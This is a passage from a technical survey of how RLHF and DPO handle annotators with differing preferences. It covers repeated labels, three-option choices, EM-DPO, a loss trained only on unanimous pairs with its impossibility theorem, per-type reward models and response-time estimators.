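The proof generalizes the example of Q and R. If a person picks option A with probability p, a sequence of d answers in which A wins w times has probability p^w · (1 − p)^(d − w), which is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d therefore produce exactly the same data. But the utility gap is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so its average can still differ between them. The possible difference depends on how closely a polynomial of degree d can approximate this logarithm. The approximation error shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a logarithmic number of repeats is necessary.

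The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap by maximum likelihood and average the estimates. It needs on the order of 1/gap² repeats. The estimates must stay within the permitted range, which biases them when the true value is near the edge, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. Aiyer and Shao do better with a series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

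Since p^k is the probability that A wins the first k comparisons, we can estimate each term without estimating p itself. The estimate of the k-th term is +1/k if A won all of the first k comparisons, −1/k if B won them all, and 0 otherwise. Stopping after d terms leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with d.

The method that needs the fewest comparisons draws the number for each person at random. Long runs are rare, so the method gives the later terms extra weight to make up for the people who stopped early. The average number of comparisons per person stays below a constant however small the gap is. This is compatible with the lower bound, which applies to the maximum number per person. Most people answer once or twice, but a few must answer many times. In simulations, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002. The number of people still has to grow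 as 1/gap².

The constants depend on how predictable people's choices can be. In Q, where the minority is almost perfectly predictable, the first d terms of the series favor the wrong response on average until d passes 160, and few annotators would judge the same two comments on a poem that many times.

### Are repeated answers independent?

These results assume that utilities have a known limit, that the noise level is known and the same for everyone, and that a person's repeated answers are independent draws. The last assumption looks doubtful because people remember what they said. If people in P repeated their first answer from memory 29 percent of the time and otherwise judged afresh, both answers would favor the second response 45.4 percent of the time. P would then be indistinguishable from Q in a dataset with two labels per person, even though everyone in P has the same preferences.

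Waiting between the two questions should weaken the effect of memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of cases. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one response much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The form allowed ties, but if we ignore them, people who picked their preferred response 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat their choice in 68 percent of cases. But memory combined with noisier judgment could produce the same rate, so this small test doesn't establish that the answers were independent.

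People may not remember their choices well, but earlier answers can still influence later ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 participants to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. Wu cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces, in which people who accepted such a swap carried the false preference into later choices. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pair again.

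Noise can also push both answers in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often form a preference on the spot, and that wording and presentation order can shape it. If both sessions show the responses in the same order, a habit of picking the first one looks like a stable preference. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistency tended in particular directions rather than averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Varying the order and wording between repeats would help expose these effects.

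### Choosing among three responses

Developers can also learn more from each answer by asking people to choose among three or more responses. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these choices can reveal preference types that pairwise comparisons cannot, even if each person answers only once.

Suppose half of people assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to blunt, moderate and gentle comments on a poem, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits fifty-fifty, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people pick the best of all three, they choose the moderate comment only 12 percent of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose it a third of the time.

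The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ from person to person. Given unlimited people and at least three options per choice, the data determine the whole distribution of weights. This requires that the features vary enough, that people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough. The logistic model must also hold for choices among three options, so a general tendency to pick the middle option would mislead the method.

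Finding the average is easier than finding the types. If rewards are weighted sums, pairs of similar responses reveal the average, because σ is almost linear near zero. If the two responses in Q differed only a tenth as much in every feature, the gaps would be +0.1 and −1, and the second response would win 48.7 percent of the time. Most labels would then favor the response with the higher average reward, although detecting this margin would take several thousand labels. The impossibility result for anonymous labels doesn't apply here because it allows arbitrary rewards.

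Many varied pairs from each person would also reveal that person's weights. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and realistic reward models have very many features.

To find the types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO, which trains a separate policy for each of a chosen number of types. It alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that an annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each type's policy predicts all of that annotator's labels. The second retrains each policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's labels by the probability that the annotator belongs to that policy's type, and updates the estimated size of each type.

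A test of EM-DPO used simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator gave one answer. For the two opposed personalities, ordinary DPO predicted choices with 53 and 51 percent accuracy. EM-DPO reached 52 and 55 percent when annotators chose between two options, and 58 percent for both personalities when they chose among three. Policies trained on data sorted by the true personality reached 76 and 77 percent, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap. For the remaining personality, ordinary DPO did better than either version of EM-DPO.

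A second test simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 two-option opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Merging its policies under the min-max regret criterion reduced the worst-off group's regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. EM-DPO can give different results from different starting points. Its division of people into a few types is also an approximation, since real preferences probably vary continuously.

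### What existing datasets record

All the methods that link labels from the same person require a record of who gave each label, and many datasets don't keep one. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined four datasets. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. Both MultiPref and MT-Bench keep the individual labels, while HelpSteer2 provides only combined scores with no annotator identities. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so different people never rate the same item, but Ghafouri and colleagues still used it to study how consistent individuals are.

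Recording a person's group does not replace recording which person gave each label. Jha found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, although MultiPref assumes that annotators within a group do not vary.

Even when a dataset records who gave each label, it may have too few labels per person. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. That could provide many pairs of labels from the same user on different prompts, as required for Lemma 5.3, but not repeated votes by each user on the same comparison.

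## A label from every type: a correct loss and its cost

Linked labels show that people disagree, but a few labels per person do not determine the average reward. Shirali and colleagues therefore also consider much richer data, in which one member of each type labels every pair of responses. They assume that developers know every annotator's type and that the types are equally common. With this data, a small change to DPO makes it converge to the policy that maximizes the average reward. However, the changed method learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the same is true of every direct loss with this guarantee.

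### Learning from unanimous pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a type with a reward gap of Δ picks the second response over the first with odds of e^Δ to 1. Members of different types answer independently, so their odds multiply. With N types and an average gap of Δ̄,

P(all pick y₂) / P(all pick y₁) = e^(Δ₁) · e^(Δ₂) · … · e^(Δ_N) = e^(N·Δ̄).

When the types agree, they therefore choose y₂ with probability σ(N · Δ̄). The individual gaps affect how often the types agree, but once they do, the probability that they chose y₂ depends on the gaps only through their average.

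In the poem example, type A prefers the blunt reply by 2 and type B prefers the gentle one by 3, so the average gap is 0.5 in favor of gentle. Both types pick gentle 11.4 percent of the time and both pick blunt 4.2 percent of the time, so gentle wins 73.1 percent of the unanimous pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Dividing that by the two types gives the correct average, 0.5. Ordinary DPO, trained on all the labels from the same people, learns a gap of 0.14.

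Proposition 6.1 turns this into a loss function. If h is the gap between the policy's induced rewards for y₂ and y₁, the loss for a pair is

- −log σ(N · h) if every type prefers y₂
- −log σ(−N · h) if every type prefers y₁
- 0 if the types disagree.

This is ordinary DPO on the unanimous pairs with β multiplied by N. The multiplication matters. Without it, the policy would still rank the responses correctly, but its reward gaps would be N times too large and it would move too far from the reference policy. (The last line of the paper's proof omits the factor, but the proposition includes it.)

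The average reward is a single reward function, so one policy can match the unanimous labels on every pair. With unlimited data, the ranking no longer depends on which responses the developers sampled. The loss also corrects the summary example, in which DPO ranked medium summaries first. The three types agree on only 9.4 percent of comparisons between a short and a medium summary, but when they agree, they pick the short one 73 percent of the time.

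Other losses have the same guarantee, including one that Shirali and colleagues give in an appendix. Like the first loss, it reduces to the DPO loss when there is only one type, and it ignores every pair with a mixed result.

### How much data the loss discards

Unanimity becomes rare as the number of types grows. The table gives the share of pairs on which all types agree in three simple populations.

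| Number of types | All are indifferent | All prefer the same response by 2 | Half prefer each response by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 79% | 21% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 28% | 0.003% |

With ten types, the loss discards most of the data even if everyone has the same fairly strong preference. Real annotators also disagree often, as Jha found among the experts in MultiPref.

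When there are few types, these percentages overstate how much extra data the unanimous loss needs, because a unanimous pair is more informative than an ordinary label. The best alternative for a single comparison is to estimate each type's gap separately and average the estimates. If all types are indifferent, the unanimous loss needs no more data than this alternative when there are two types, twice as much when there are four, and 51 times as much when there are ten.

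The loss needs far more comparisons when a minority has strong preferences. Population Q is equivalent to 20 equally common types, 17 with a gap of +1 and three with a gap of −10. When all 20 agree, they almost always prefer the first response, which has the higher average reward, so the loss eventually ranks the responses correctly. But all 20 agree in only about one in five billion comparisons.

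### Why no direct loss can use disagreement

Theorem 6.2 concerns losses that sum one term per pair, where each term depends on the labels, and on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are more than three equally common types, any such loss that is consistent for every population must ignore all pairs on which the labels disagree.

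The proof first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through h. Changing the rewards of other responses changes the total probability the optimal policy gives y₁ and y₂, but not the average gap between their rewards. A consistent loss therefore cannot depend on that total.

With unlimited data, the loss must also be flat at the correct answer. Each possible pattern of labels contributes a slope, the derivative of its loss term with respect to h. For every population, the slopes, weighted by how often each pattern occurs, must add up to zero when h equals the average gap.

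Shirali and colleagues then choose extreme populations. If all types except one are almost certain of their answers, practically only two patterns can occur, and the condition links the slopes of those two. If all except two are almost certain, four patterns can occur. Combining the conditions leaves

slope · (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0,

where p and q are the probabilities that the two uncertain types pick y₂. Since this must hold for all values of p and q, the slope is zero. The argument needs all four patterns to contain some disagreement, which is why the paper requires at least four types.

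An example with two types shows the reason for the result. The types have gaps of 2 and 0 in one population, and 4 and −2 in a second. The average gap is 1 in both, so the correct policy is the same, but the types disagree on 50 percent of pairs in the first population and 87 percent in the second. Ordinary DPO uses all of these labels and learns a gap of 0.80 for the first population and 0.20 for the second.

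More generally, let the two gaps be θ + d and θ − d, so that the average is θ whatever the value of d. Compared with the chance that both types pick y₁, the chance that both pick y₂ is e^(2θ) times as large. The corresponding figures are e^(θ+d) for the first type alone picking y₂ and e^(θ−d) for the second type alone. If s₁ and s₂ are the slopes for unanimous choices of y₁ and y₂, and a and b are the slopes for the two kinds of disagreement, a consistent loss must satisfy

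s₁ + s₂ · e^(2θ) + e^θ · (a · e^d + b · e^(−d)) = 0.

The slopes can't depend on d, because the loss depends only on h. But the equation must hold for every d, and the part in brackets stays constant only if a and b are both zero. The same calculation works for any larger number of types, since each pattern of disagreement adds its own exponential and different exponentials cannot cancel in every population. The result therefore also holds for two and three types, which the paper's theorem does not cover.

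Mixed pairs are still useful because their labels show how often each type picks y₂, and therefore each type's gap. To use this information, a method has to treat the types separately before averaging, which a loss that contains only the policy's own gap cannot do. The corrected loss from the previous section works around this by adding an estimate of the variance, but it is only approximate.

The theorem also requires the loss to work for every population and to recover the size of the average gaps. If developers need only the ranking and assume that preferences are symmetric around the average, the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues can learn from every label, including anonymous ones. This assumption always holds for two equally common types, because their gaps lie at equal distances on either side of the average, but it can fail with three or more types.

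### The test on a language model

In the simulation with 40 prompts arranged in a circle, Shirali and colleagues found that the loss from Proposition 6.1 produced a policy close to the optimum. The loss discarded the pairs whose labels disagreed, but they had generated a large dataset, so discarding those pairs had little visible effect.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 open language model, on prompts and response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They replaced the human labels with those of three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium texts, counting the prompt and response together. This left 160,800 pairs for training and 17,104 for testing. They could calculate the true average reward exactly, so they measured how often each trained model's ranking of a test pair matched the ranking by that reward.

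For the baseline, one randomly chosen type labeled each pair, and training ignored the types. The alternative used the unanimous loss. The researchers trained both a policy and a reward model with each method, using five random seeds.

| Trained model | Types ignored | Unanimous loss | Gain across seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 |

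The unanimous loss did better with every seed, but the experiment did not test how much discarding data hurts performance. When the three simulated annotators disagreed about a pair, the researchers redrew their labels until they agreed, so every training pair ended up with a unanimous label. Real annotators would have to answer the same question repeatedly. If all three types are indifferent between two responses, reaching agreement takes four rounds on average, or twelve labels instead of the baseline's one.

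Unanimous labels are also less noisy, which may explain part of the gain. If all three types prefer a response by 0.5, a single annotator picks it 62 percent of the time, but when three annotators agree, they pick it 82 percent of the time. The comparison would have been fairer if both methods had received the same total number of labels. The simulated types were also simple functions of length, which a reward model can learn far more easily than real differences in values.

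The choice between a policy and a reward model mattered more than the choice of loss. A reward model that ignored the types ranked 89.6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 71.7 percent for a policy trained with the correct loss. The policies used a uniform reference policy, which developers don't normally use for DPO, so this difference may not hold in ordinary training. It does suggest that reward models might be worth the extra work.

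### A reward model for each type

Shirali and colleagues suggest an indirect method that uses all the labels. Developers fit a separate reward model to each type's labels, average the models' rewards, and use the averages to relabel a dataset of response pairs. They then run DPO on the new labels. If the reward models are accurate, the new labels resemble those of a single person whose reward function is the population average, which is the case DPO was designed for.

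The new labels should be random, and y₂ should win with probability σ(average reward gap). If the response with the higher average reward always won, DPO would keep widening the gap between the policy's induced rewards, and the size of the preference would be lost.

The method does not need every type to label the same pairs, since each reward model learns only from its own type's labels. The method can also label new responses without more human annotation. Developers need to know each annotator's type when they collect the data, but not the type of the person who later uses the model.

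Population Q shows how much this can reduce the data needed. The first response has the higher average reward if the minority's gap is below about −5.7. If the minority never chooses the second response in 2,000 labels, which is likely when the true gap is −10, then the gap is almost certainly below −6. Together with 2,000 labels from the majority, this is enough to determine which response has the higher average reward, whereas the unanimous loss would need billions of pairs. The exact size of the minority's gap would still be unclear.

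The averaging method requires training and storing a reward model for every type. Shirali and colleagues did not test it themselves, but they cite earlier evidence that relabeling followed by DPO works well in practice. The DPO step also has a weakness unrelated to disagreement. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that DPO's derivation assumes a policy that can take any form. A real model is more limited, so DPO in effect replaces the true reward function with one that the model can express, which may distort a correctly averaged reward. The unanimous loss has the same weakness.

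Later work has tested parts of the method. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) fits reward models to separate groups of workers and finds that they match each group's preferences better. The study is preliminary by its own account and recommends comparing this gain with the extra computation required. It measures accuracy only on known preferences and does not test what a language model trained on these rewards would write.

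Separate models may waste data by learning the same thing several times. People who disagree about tone may still agree that a reply should be accurate and readable. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) prove in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a method with separate reward models is suboptimal at learning traits that groups share. Their alternative learns these traits from all the groups together, and its win rate was up to 20 percent higher than that of MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF aims to help the worst-off group, so this result does not show how much sharing would improve average performance.

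*PAFO* (2026) uses a simpler form of sharing. It first trains a reward model on everyone's labels, which mostly reflect the majority, and then continues training a copy on the minority's labels. The minority's model can then keep what it learned from the larger dataset, but each group still ends up with its own model.

The number of models can also grow quickly when groups overlap. A person may be a nurse, a parent and a recent immigrant, and each may affect their preferences. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that treating every combination of K groups separately can create up to 2^K learning problems, each with only a fraction of the data. With ten groups, that is up to 1,024 problems.

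Developers must also decide how to divide a limited labeling budget among the types. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly picks the query with the largest estimated gain in welfare. The algorithm can favor chosen groups, or groups whose preferences the model currently predicts poorly. To estimate the average accurately, developers should instead collect more labels from types with predictable choices, because the size of a strong preference is harder to estimate. For a single comparison, a type with a gap of 4 should get nearly four times as many labels as an indifferent type.

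### When the types are unknown

The unanimous loss and the averaging method both assume that developers can sort annotators into types whose members share the same rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that researchers who train several reward models typically group annotators by demographics or patterns in their answers. If a group still contains people with different preferences, its reward model has the same problem as DPO on anonymous labels. The EM-DPO method of Chidambaram and colleagues instead infers the types from the labels.

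*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) avoids types by recording how long each person takes to choose. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one response or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. People with strong preferences tend to reach the threshold sooner, so a quick choice suggests a large reward gap. In Q, the minority would choose the first response quickly, but everyone in P has the same mild preference, so they would take longer whichever response they chose.

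The paper proves that its estimator converges to the true average preference even if each anonymous person gives only one label. The impossibility result for anonymous labels does not apply here because it assumes that developers see only the choices, and this estimator also uses response times. Response times are easy to record without identifying or tracking anyone. But the guarantee depends on how well the drift-diffusion model describes the way people compare chatbot responses. People may also take longer for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as long responses, slow reading or an interruption.
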